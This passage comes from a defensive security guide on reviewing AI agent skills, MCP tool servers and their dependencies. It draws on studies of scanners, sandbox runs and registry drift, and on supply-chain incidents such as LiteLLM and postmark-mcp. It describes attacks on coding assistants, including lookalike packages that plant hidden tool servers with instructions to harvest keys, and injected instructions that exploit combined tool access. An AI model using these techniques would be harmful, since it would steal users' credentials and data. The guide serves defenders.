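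Li and colleagues also concluded that less popular applications use riskier functions, but their table contradicts this. They attribute 1,837 "API calls" to applications with at most ten GitHub stars, far more than to any other group. However, the column adds up to 2,562, the total number of applications, so it must count applications rather than calls. The figure for this group is high because most applications have few stars. System functions appear in 45% of the applications with up to ten stars, 68% of those with 101 to 1,000, and 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000. Popular projects probably contain more code, so a search is more likely to find these functions in them.

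Pandey and colleagues found a similar pattern in skills. On skillsmp, the share with notable exposure rose from 35.5% in the least popular group to 42.6% in the most popular. On ClawHub, it rose from 62.4% to 69.6%. The share with signs of malice fell with popularity on ClawHub, from 4.6% to 2.0%, but showed no trend on skillsmp. Popular packages may be less likely to come from attackers, but they are probably no less powerful.

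### Why a declared tool list restricts nothing

A skill's author can use an optional field called `allowed-tools` to list tools that the agent may use without asking the user first. Despite its name, the field doesn't block other tools in at least one major agent, according to Pandey and colleagues. It only changes whether the agent asks for confirmation. A skill that lists only file reading can still tell the agent to run a shell command, and if the author adds the shell to the list, the agent can run that command without asking the user.

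According to the skills specification, the field is experimental and support for it may vary between agents, as Willison (2025) noted. A reviewer therefore has to check how the agent in use treats it. Even an accurate list can't limit a script once the agent has started it, because the script doesn't go through the agent's tools.

Few authors use the field. Pandey and colleagues could read the metadata of 6,061 skills, and 770 of them (12.7%) declared any tools. They compared each of these declarations with the capabilities inferred from the package:

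| Declaration | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something the package can do | 457 | 59% |
| Lists something the package doesn't need | 304 | 39% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 157 skills had both kinds of error. Authors most often left out shell and network access, and most often overstated file reading.

If the skill's author leaves the shell out of the declaration, the reviewer gets a false picture of the skill, but the agent still asks before running a command. If the author lists the shell unnecessarily, as in the smaller group of 304 skills, the declaration itself removes that safeguard and the agent runs commands without asking.

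Studies of phone apps and browser extensions mainly found the opposite problem, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so its developer has a reason to request everything, whereas a skill can still use a tool that its author didn't declare.

The 59% figure may understate the problem. The field has no term for access to credentials or environment variables, so the researchers left both out of the comparison. A skill counted as a match could still read the user's access tokens. Authors on ClawHub used the field almost twice as often as authors on skillsmp, but less accurately, leaving something out of 88% of their declarations, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

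A reviewer can check each claim in the declaration, and should delete any pre-approved tool the task doesn't need. Only the agent's own settings or the operating system can enforce limits.

### Dangerous combinations, with and without malice

Pandey and colleagues scored each skill's threat and exposure separately. They labeled a skill suspicious if its threat score was 0.50 or higher and malicious if it was 0.70 or higher. The exposure score runs from 0 to 10 and uses factors from an early version of OWASP's AIVSS.

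| Exposure level | Malicious verdict | Suspicious verdict | Benign verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 154 | 34 | 561 |
| High | 52 | 75 | 745 |
| Medium | 0 | 23 | 1,007 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 3,658 |
| All levels | 206 | 132 | 5,971 |

Of the 338 skills (5.4%) with a suspicious or malicious verdict, 315 had high or critical exposure. About four times as many skills, 1,306, had high or critical exposure but a benign verdict. A marketplace or company that checks only for malice will approve all 1,306 without asking whether anyone needs that much access.

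The scanner found 628 skills, about one in ten, with the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. It also found 397 that could both access credentials and use the network. Data could leak through these skills, but the researchers didn't observe any leaks. They suggest that marketplaces send such skills to human reviewers, since there are few enough to read by hand.

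A company should check for the same combinations across everything installed on one agent. A skill that reads customer records and a tool server that posts to a public website may each pass review alone, but together they could let an attacker publish those records by injecting an instruction. Reviewers can spot such pairs by adding each new package as a row in the agent's existing capability table.

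High exposure alone isn't a reason to refuse a skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) describes a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's disk using the access token from the user's desktop session. A scanner gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub's overall verdict was clean because the skill discloses what it does and needs the access to do it.

A well-meaning author can also publish something a reviewer should reject. Koc and colleagues mention a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it also accepted commands through Telegram and a local channel, without clear access control or proper documentation. The skill should check who is sending each command, and its author should document both channels or remove them.

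About a third of the skills with any sign of threat in Pandey and colleagues' study were offensive security tools that their authors published openly. Whether to allow one is a question of policy, since a penetration tester may need a tool that an accounts department doesn't.

### Running the package and recording what did not run

In the sandbox run, the reviewer installs the package on an isolated machine with made-up data and fake credentials, and records the programs it starts, the files it changes and the addresses it contacts. If a fake access key turns up in outgoing traffic to an undocumented address, the reviewer has strong evidence of credential theft.

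Liu and colleagues used this method to confirm which skills were malicious. They first searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate several times with different inputs, for up to 60 seconds. Two researchers examined by hand the 762 candidates that produced a warning sign, such as an undocumented connection, and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

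The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated during the 60-second sandbox run. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions, and 4.9% were legitimate security tools. Code with an inactive trigger isn't necessarily an attack, but the sandbox run can't show whether it is, so the 157 confirmed cases are a minimum.

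Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 skills, including those that looked harmless. Static analysis and the sandbox run often disagreed:

| Found by | Threat | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox run only | 33 | 708 |
| Either | 336 | 3,339 |

Static analysis and the sandbox run agreed on only 29% of the skills with an exposure flag, partly because they detect different things. Static analysis found unvetted third-party components in 703 skills, while the sandbox run found them in one, because an unpinned dependency is visible in the text but may do nothing unusual in a single run. The sandbox run found more actions that reached beyond the part of the system where they started, with 730 cases against 526 for static analysis.

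Some of the disagreement may also come from errors. One model read the packages, another usually judged the recordings, and the researchers had no independent list of correct answers. The 29% figure therefore doesn't measure how often either method is right. A reviewer should use both methods and investigate anything either one finds.

A sandbox test also needs a control run, in which the agent does the same task without the package. Pandey and colleagues ran most skills only once, without a control, so they couldn't tell whether the skill or the agent caused an action. They tried to correct for this by ignoring programs that appeared in at least half of all runs.

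This weakens one of their comparisons. They inferred that half the skills could use a shell, but recorded shell use for only 518, about one in twelve. They also recorded reads of environment variables for exactly 518 skills, the same number they analysed with the second of their two static-analysis models. In the smaller group that had control runs, both actions appeared in every control. The figure of 518 may therefore reflect how the sandbox handled one batch of skills rather than what the skills did.

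After the run, the reviewer goes back through the capability list and marks what ran and what didn't. The table shows an invented record for the report-uploading skill, with two extra features added for illustration:

| Part of the package | Sandbox result | Still to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | Opened only the made-up report | Whether it accepts paths outside the reports folder |
| Reads the access token | Used the fake token | What the real token can access |
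| Uploads the report | Contacted the documented address | What the service keeps |
| Sends to a second address if the upload fails | Did not run | Who controls the address; force a failure and run it again |
| Setup script that nothing mentions | Did not run | Why it changes the agent's settings; remove it if there is no good reason |

Without the last two rows, someone reading the report might take a quiet sandbox run as evidence about the whole package.

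The static review should also list the package's dependencies. In Pandey and colleagues' study, 2,830 of the 2,871 skills with dependencies (99%) left at least one without a fixed version, so the code could change after approval. The researchers checked that each dependency existed but not that it was the one the skill's author meant, so an attacker's package with a similar name would pass.

### How far to trust a scanner's verdict

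Many marketplaces show a scanner's verdict next to each package, and a busy reviewer may rely on it. Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills and got the same verdict 84% of the time. Most changes involved skills already under suspicion and close to a threshold. They estimate that benign verdicts are about 98% consistent.

People also read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had judged benign and found no missed threats. This makes it unlikely that more than about 2.1% of the benign verdicts are wrong. But 2.1% of 5,971 is about 125 skills, so the number of missed threats could still be large compared with the 338 skills the scanner flagged. The researchers hadn't finished checking the flagged skills and give no figure for how many are malicious, so the 5.4% figure has less support than the benign verdicts.

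Scanners often disagree about the same skill. Koc and colleagues compared three of them on 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, flagged 7.75%. A search for risky patterns in code and text flagged 6.57%. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for excessive authority and undisclosed behaviour, flagged 48.7%. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner.

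The scanners look for different problems, so averaging their results would make little sense. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's overall review classified as malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 14. SkillSpector had flagged more of the skills that ClawHub classified as suspicious, 75.3% compared with VirusTotal's 12.7%. An antivirus result helps find known malware but reveals little about whether a skill requests too much access.

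None of this shows which scanner is most accurate. ClawHub's overall verdict also comes from an AI model that takes the three scanners' results into account. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were assessing their own organisations' registry and scanner. But unlike Metano Labs, they released the dataset, so others can check their counts.

Flag rates differ just as much between marketplaces. *Context Matters* reports that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, Skills.sh's flagged 23% and SkillsDirectory's flagged 6%. For 2,887 flagged cases, the paper compared each skill with the GitHub project it came from, checking whether it matched the project's documentation and code and considering the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

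This comparison helps clear up false alarms. A skill that runs deployment commands looks suspicious on its own but makes sense inside a deployment project. However, the comparison doesn't rule out an attacker who writes a matching project. It also doesn't reduce exposure, because the deployment skill can still delete a company's servers if someone tricks the agent that uses it.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier survey with the same first author as the sandbox study, found at least one flaw in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. That total combines flaws of different severity. Almost half of the flawed skills, 12.8% of all skills, had only low-severity problems such as unpinned dependencies. Another 8.1% of all skills had medium-severity problems, and 5.2% had high-severity ones.

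When the researchers reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23, although they describe the high-severity patterns as strongly suggesting malice. In a test on 200 skills that people had labelled, their scanner was right 86.7% of the time when it reported a flaw, and it found 82.5% of the flawed skills. It sometimes wrongly flagged legitimate security tools and missed attacks that described harmful actions in innocent-sounding language.

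In that survey, a pattern search and a set of language-based detectors together produced 12,847 candidates for closer analysis, but only 128 appeared in both sets of results. A clean result from one tool is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when the tool is good at finding the problems it was designed for.

### Tool servers need tests of their inputs

The worst flaws in tool servers are often the same kinds found in other software. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the public CVE catalogue for "MCP" and found 119 records. Many concerned unrelated technologies with the same abbreviation, and 24 were confirmed flaws in Model Context Protocol software. Of these 24, 21 were critical or high severity, and 18 came from failing to check input properly.

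Anthropic's own server for Git, a tool for managing code, had three critical flaws. In one, the server passed arguments from the model to Git commands without checking them, so anyone who could influence the model might run other commands. In another, it failed to enforce the limit on which folders it could use. Anthropic fixed both in version 2025.12.17. Choosing a reputable publisher reduces the risk of malicious code, but these flaws were mistakes that a reviewer could have found in the code.

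For each tool, the reviewer should follow every argument to where the server uses it. If an argument becomes part of a command, the server should accept only expected values and run the command without a shell. If it becomes a file path, the server should work out the full path before checking that it lies in the permitted folder. Arguments that become web addresses or database queries need similar checks. The reviewer should also record the version of the host's MCP software, because 13 of the 24 flaws were in clients or development kits rather than servers.

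Padilla tested 414 public servers while they were running, which can reveal problems in how an operator has set them up. The tests led to 68 security reports, each of which Padilla had checked by hand. In one server, text from a search box could change the database query. Another would fetch any web address, potentially including internal ones, until its developer limited it to approved sites.

In that second case, a request for an internal cloud address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the baseline. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect. Padilla goes further and takes it as confirmation that the server could reach the internal service, but retrieved no response, so the delay doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained credentials.

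A server without OAuth may still require a key or another kind of token, so the 91.8% without OAuth were not all open to anyone. Padilla reports the number of open servers for only one round of scanning, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential. Padilla also excluded servers that rejected the test requests from the 414, so open servers are overrepresented in that group.

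Before installing a tool server, a company can test it with the operator's permission. The reviewer calls each tool without a login, with an expired login, and with one user's login to request another user's record. The server should refuse all three calls. The reviewer then sends harmless but invalid paths and addresses to see whether the server checks its inputs.

### What each sample represents

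Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 5.4%, mainly because researchers count different things. Liu and colleagues report the lowest share, 157 of 98,380 skills, and counted a skill only if a sandbox produced evidence and two people agreed. ClawHub's automated review classified 0.3% of its skills as malicious. Pandey and colleagues' 5.4% includes both malicious and suspicious verdicts, and malicious verdicts alone account for 3.3% of skills.

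Pandey and colleagues note that 5.4% is close to the 5.2% with high-severity flaws in the earlier survey, and call this weak evidence for their figure. The evidence is very weak, because one team measured a model's judgement of intent and the other counted matches to a fixed list of patterns. A single publisher can also change such rates. One account was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed skills, all imitating well-known brands. Marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

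| Study | What the researchers examined | What the results can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills, without the most popular and the unused ones | Rates for whole marketplaces; how many flagged skills are malicious |
| Liu and colleagues, survey of flaws | 31,132 English-language skills, December 2025 | The authors' intentions; skills deleted before the study |
| Liu and colleagues, sandbox study | 98,380 skills, January 2026, of which 4,287 ran in a sandbox | Attacks that the first search missed or that need longer runs |
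| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills in one registry, May 2026 | Which scanner is right |
| Li and colleagues | Source code of 2,562 MCP applications from one directory | Whether a model can trigger the functions, or whether checks protect them |
| Padilla | 414 public servers that answered test requests, July 2026 | Local servers; remote servers that turn strangers away |
| He and colleagues | 24 published vulnerabilities, up to February 2026 | How common such flaws are |

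All seven samples come from public sources, so they exclude private skills and internal tool servers, which often have the most direct access to a company's data. These private tools are less likely to be written by malicious strangers, but they can contain the same errors in input checks and access control, so they need the same review.

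## Controlling dependencies and updates

Plugins, like browser extensions, can change after a review, and so can the packages they depend on. An approval should therefore state which changes the organisation will accept and who checks them.

### How approved software turns harmful

If a developer sells a plugin or loses control of the account that publishes it, the next update may be harmful. An attacker can also add malicious code to a package that the plugin uses, without changing the plugin itself.

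A lookalike name can lead someone to install a different program from the one a reviewer approved. In February 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* listed 19 malicious packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Some had names such as `claud-code` and `opencraw`, which are one letter off from the names of real AI tools. The malware changed the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants to add its own tool server, which contained hidden instructions to collect the user's keys.

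Newer cases follow the same pattern. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a fake extension in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. The extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a tunnel to the outside. In December, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported on tool servers that posed as cryptocurrency exchange tools. They started their malware before the agent's first tool call, so asking users to approve each call would not have stopped it from starting.

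A remote tool server can change without anyone installing anything, because its code runs on the operator's machines. Someone who steals an integration's access token can use it directly, without going through the approved software.

### Drift in the MCP registry

*Drift* is a change in what an installed plugin offers or where it connects while its name stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured drift across the whole public MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in August 2026.

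Of these servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared the descriptions, packages and remote addresses of consecutive versions. At least one of these fields had changed in 51.1% of the servers, and 40.6% had changed silently, with every identifier staying the same while the meaning or destination changed.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
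| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 4.2% |

Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, even a corrected typo, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had rewritten theirs, so the 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds. The 4.2%, or 370 servers, that moved to a different host are more serious. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

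In other ways, the census understates drift. The registry stores no tool definitions, so a server could rewrite every description the model reads and the registry would not record the change. Kraishan also compared only 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions, although the registry's totals imply about 51,000.

Among servers that changed, the median time from first publication to first change was 0 days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed, but that would be true only for someone who installed the server on the day it was published. Many developers probably correct their listings within hours, and a user who installs the server a month later never sees the first version.

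### What the scanner found, and how much of it was real

Kraishan also fetched source code for 14,353 servers, two thirds of the registry, and used a scanner to search it for 31 patterns of weakness. Kraishan checked 42 findings of each type by hand to estimate the scanner's *precision*, the share of its findings that were real. Multiplying the observed rate by the precision removes the expected false alarms.

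The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers as open to the network without proper access control. Of the 42 findings checked, 30 were real, a precision of 0.71, so the corrected rate is about 6.8% (9.57% × 0.71).

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
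| Fetches unchecked addresses | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad authority | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Poorly protected secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Passes on the caller's token | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

The rate for unpinned dependencies is far below the 99% that Pandey and colleagues found among skills with dependencies, perhaps because Kraishan's scanner looked for dependencies with no version limit at all.

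Command injection warnings need manual review because a pattern can find code that runs a command, but someone has to trace the data to see whether outside text reaches it. Only 7 of the 42 checked findings were real, so the 152 flagged servers probably include about 25 real cases. Rejecting all 152 would wrongly exclude about 127 servers, while ignoring the warnings would leave about 25 on which an attacker might run commands. A team can let the unpinned-dependency check block a release automatically, since it is right 93% of the time.

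After correction, the share of servers with a high-severity weakness falls from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. Kraishan regards the corrected figures as lower bounds, and they may be far too low for at least one type of weakness. In 120 files that the scanner had not flagged, Kraishan found two real problems, both involving passed-on tokens. Kraishan calls this 1.7% miss rate small. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if it held for all 248,817 files, more than 4,000 would contain a missed problem.

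The scanner found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions, but it could recognise only obvious wording. The result is evidence that crude attacks of this kind are uncommon in the registry, though subtle ones could still be common.

### Drift and popularity as warning signs

Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). For example, if 8% of the stable servers had such a finding, about 20% of the drifting servers would.

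The ratio doesn't show that drift makes servers less safe. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both the drift and the weaker security. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of code or for whether a server runs remotely. Remote servers have more fields that can change and more network code to get wrong. Drift is a good reason to look at a server again, and anyone can check for it without the source code.

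Popularity offers only weak protection. The correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of findings was almost zero (0.008). In a model that held code size and age equal, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of stars multiplied the odds of a high-severity finding by 0.78. A server with 1,000 stars would have about a fifth of the odds of an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers also tend to have more code, which raises the odds.

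Kraishan also divided the servers into ten groups by popularity and found the highest rate of serious findings, 18.6%, in the second-lowest group. Because 7,156 servers had no stars, the lowest groups consist entirely of servers with none, and the order among them is arbitrary. The paper's suggested explanation, that these servers were visible enough to attract users but not reviewers, therefore can't be right.

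### Cyberhaven's browser extension

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data. On December 24, 2024, one of its employees followed a link in a phishing email to Google's real page for granting access to outside applications, and authorised an app called "Privacy Policy Extension". According to Cyberhaven (2024), the attacker never obtained the employee's password. The employee had multi-factor authentication switched on, but Google didn't ask for it. The app's permission let the attacker upload a new version of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension, which passed the Chrome Web Store's review.

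According to Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, malicious code in the extension was active for just over 25 hours from 1:32 UTC on December 25. Cyberhaven's security team noticed it after 22 hours. While it was active, browsers that updated automatically received the code, which could copy cookies and login sessions. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the code targeted Facebook, though Ting says the attacker was also after logins to AI platforms.

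Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that investigators identified more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in total, that the same campaign may have compromised. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* lists several AI assistants, including TinaMind, whose traffic Vekaria and colleagues had tested.

Cyberhaven now requires its security team to approve any outside app's access to company accounts, and alerts the team whenever a new version of its browser extension appears in the store. An assessor can ask any extension vendor whether it does the same.

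### A copied mail server

Postmark is a service that applications use to send email. Someone copied the code of a legitimate Postmark tool server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email.

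ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025. Snyk published its warning, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), nine days later. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 total downloads, while SC Media reports 1,500 a week. Both can be right only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week. Neither figure shows how many people sent mail through the package.

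A reviewer who read version 1.0.15 line by line would have found nothing wrong, but asking Postmark would have revealed that the company had never published its server on npm.

### LiteLLM in March and October 2026

LiteLLM is a widely used library and gateway that lets an application call many companies' models through one interface. It often holds the API keys for all of them, so it is a valuable target. Attackers distributed malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

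The first attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner. In late February, attackers stole an access token from the project. Its developer, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen the new ones, according to Trend Micro. On March 19, they used credentials that still worked to point 76 of 77 release tags of a Trivy component at malicious code. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without a pinned version, so on March 24 it picked up the malicious code, which stole LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

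The attackers then uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report them, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the exposure lasted only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000.

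PyPI estimates from these figures that 40–50% of installations fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it pinned its dependencies. But people who had never chosen LiteLLM could receive the malicious version through an agent framework or tool server that depended on it.

In August, researchers found an archive of stolen data linked to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Corgea (2026) cautions that such totals cover several linked attacks between March 19 and 24, not just the one on LiteLLM.

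LiteLLM then tightened its release process by signing its container images and allowing only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. In October, it temporarily widened publishing rights so that two engineers could ship daily fixes. On October 21, an attacker used GitHub tokens stolen from three engineers to change the release process, approve a release and delete the records. The company's own system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

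An intruder got the GitHub tokens from a log after breaking into an internal copy of LiteLLM's gateway, which the company ran and which was reachable from the internet. Claude Code sometimes includes the user's GitHub token in a response, so a gateway that logs responses also stores the token, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) explains. An assessor who lists a gateway as a channel should therefore also list its logs as stored data and check them for credentials.

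Several security firms noticed the malicious version within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, but it stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The account of how the intruder got the tokens comes from the first day of the company's investigation, and LiteLLM later said parts of its early incident updates were wrong or incomplete.

### Start with an inventory

When an organisation learns of a bad release, it first has to find out whether it runs that release. A *bill of materials* helps by listing a product's components, their versions and the components they depend on. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM could tell its users they were safe because it didn't use the package. The list should also include the tools that build and test the software, since Trivy was one of those, and any model files the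 organisation hosts, because attackers can tamper with them too.

For a tool server, a list of packages leaves out what the model reads. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, propose a bill of materials that also records each tool's description and parameters, which parameters are risky, where data can enter and leave, and which checks the server makes. An entry for the notes server of the hypothetical mail-and-web assistant might look like this:

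| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Package from the publisher's official page, with version and hash |
| Dependencies | Every package, with version and hash |
| Save note | Approved description and parameters; stores text from outsiders |
| Run command | Approved description and parameters; the command is high-risk; server accepts only listed commands |
| Connections | None outside the machine |
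| Credentials within reach | The user's GitHub token |
| Responsible person | Whoever approves updates |

Hao and Tan tested automatic checks of such records on email, document and cryptocurrency workflows. The checks looked for four mistakes, such as accepting any recipient for a message, and scored 0.727 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms with missed problems. After the researchers repaired the servers, findings fell from 27 to 16. They tested only a small set of their own servers, so the results don't show how well the checks work elsewhere. They also found that static records can't reveal data moving between tools during use. Detecting that requires a log of the actual calls.

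### Pin versions with hashes

*Pinning* fixes a dependency to one exact version so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. A version name alone isn't enough, because the code behind the name can change, as it did in the Trivy attack. A *hash* is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so if even one character changes, the hash no longer matches the pinned one and the installer rejects the file.

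PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. It warns that `pip freeze`, which many developers use for this purpose, records only names and versions. Container images are safer to pin by hash than by label, because a label can later point to a different build. In October, LiteLLM's `latest` and `main-stable` labels both pointed to a malicious build for about two and a half hours.

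A pin preserves whatever version the organisation chose, good or bad, so the organisation should review a version before pinning it. Pinning has no effect on a remote tool server's code, because the organisation can pin only the server's address and the tools it offers. Browser extensions are also hard to pin, because the store normally updates them. After its own incident, Cyberhaven planned to host its own extension and let customers control when they receive new versions.

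### Check where a release came from

*Provenance* is a record, usually signed, of which source code and build system produced a package. Auditing the code on GitHub does not replace checking provenance, because the published package can differ from that code. In the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers changed only the published packages, and the source code on GitHub stayed clean, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

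In September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of a memory plugin for the OpenClaw agent. These versions lacked the usual link to the project's source code, according to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*. A provenance check that required this link would have blocked them.

The container images in the October attack on LiteLLM had valid signatures, but the build record named the source as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real project, `BerriAI/litellm`. Comparing the recorded source with the approved one would have exposed the added hyphen, which checking only that a signature exists would have missed.

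The third attack would have passed both checks. In May, attackers hijacked the release system of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The project's own release system built them, so they carried valid provenance, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). Provenance shows which system built a package, but not whether an attacker controlled that system.

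### Delay routine updates, but not urgent fixes

A *cooldown* is a rule that the installer must ignore any release younger than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example. The incidents above suggest what such a delay would achieve:

| Malicious release | Time until detection or public warning | Would three days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 6 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | Yes |
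| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | 22 hours | Yes, if the browser had allowed a delay |
| `postmark-mcp`, September 2025 | About 9 days | No |

A cooldown works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime. That is likely for a library with millions of downloads, but much less likely for an obscure tool server. Malware can also delay part of its attack. The lookalike packages found in February stole some credentials within seconds, but on developers' machines they delayed the second stage for 48 to 96 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. For little-known plugins, a week or two is safer than three days, and the organisation should review the changes itself.

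Delaying updates also carries risk, as LiteLLM's users found. After the March attack, the company recommended version 1.82.6 or earlier as safe. That version had a flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the code that checks API keys. Anyone who stayed pinned to 1.82.6 was safe from the malware but exposed to database attacks until they moved to 1.83.7 or later. The October intruder may also have used a recently patched flaw to get into the company's internal gateway, though LiteLLM had not confirmed this.

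Publishing a fix can increase the danger, because attackers can use AI agents to work out the flaw from the patch. LiteLLM therefore plans to give organisations the most serious fixes through a private registry before publishing them.

A sensible policy is to delay updates by default but make an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, exempt these fixes from their delay. Because an attacker can describe a malicious release as urgent, someone should confirm before making an exception that a separate advisory names both the flaw and the fixed version, then compare the new code with the old and run it in a sandbox.

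How quickly to act depends on who can reach the flaw. If strangers can reach it over the internet, the organisation should install the fix the same day or switch off the affected function until it can. If only signed-in staff can reach it, or the application never uses the faulty code, waiting a few days is usually less risky than installing the fix immediately.

### Compare tool descriptions between versions

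Because the MCP registry doesn't keep old tool definitions, the organisation has to save its own copy. When someone approves a server, the host should record the server's address and each tool's name, description and parameters. At every later connection, it should fetch the list again and compare it with the saved copy. If anything differs, the host should withhold the changed tool from the model until a person has read the new text.

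Kraishan recommends that client software pin server addresses and package hashes in this way, and require the user's consent again when a server moves to a new host. Since half of the multi-version servers changed something, a team with many servers will get a lot of alerts. It can approve small wording changes quickly and spend its time on new tools, new parameters, new hosts, and descriptions that contain instructions for the model about other tools.

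The comparison covers only what a server advertises. The malicious line in `postmark-mcp` was in the code that sent the mail, so adding it didn't require changing a tool description. Pinning a local server's package by hash prevents its code from changing unnoticed. The organisation can't see a remote server's code, so it should limit the data and credentials that server receives.

### Revoke tokens after a compromise

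Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* cites a warning from the security firm CloudSEK that credentials stolen through a malicious package can stay usable for weeks or months after the package is removed. Thieves also resell access to AI models, and some companies lost millions of dollars in charges before they noticed.

The organisation should first stop the affected software and disconnect the machine. It should then use the inventory to list every credential the software could read, and revoke them all at once. Aqua Security replaced its tokens gradually, which gave attackers the opening that led to the LiteLLM compromise. New tokens should go only to a clean machine, since any malware still running on the old one could copy them.

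After the October attack, even starting Python to look for the malicious LiteLLM version ran the malware again, so LiteLLM advised rebuilding affected environments. The assistant's settings also need checking, because the TanStack malware added commands that made Claude Code rerun the malware at every launch, and the February packages left behind a hidden tool server. The memory plugin also exposed users' prompts to the attacker, so its users had to replace any password or key they had typed into a chat.

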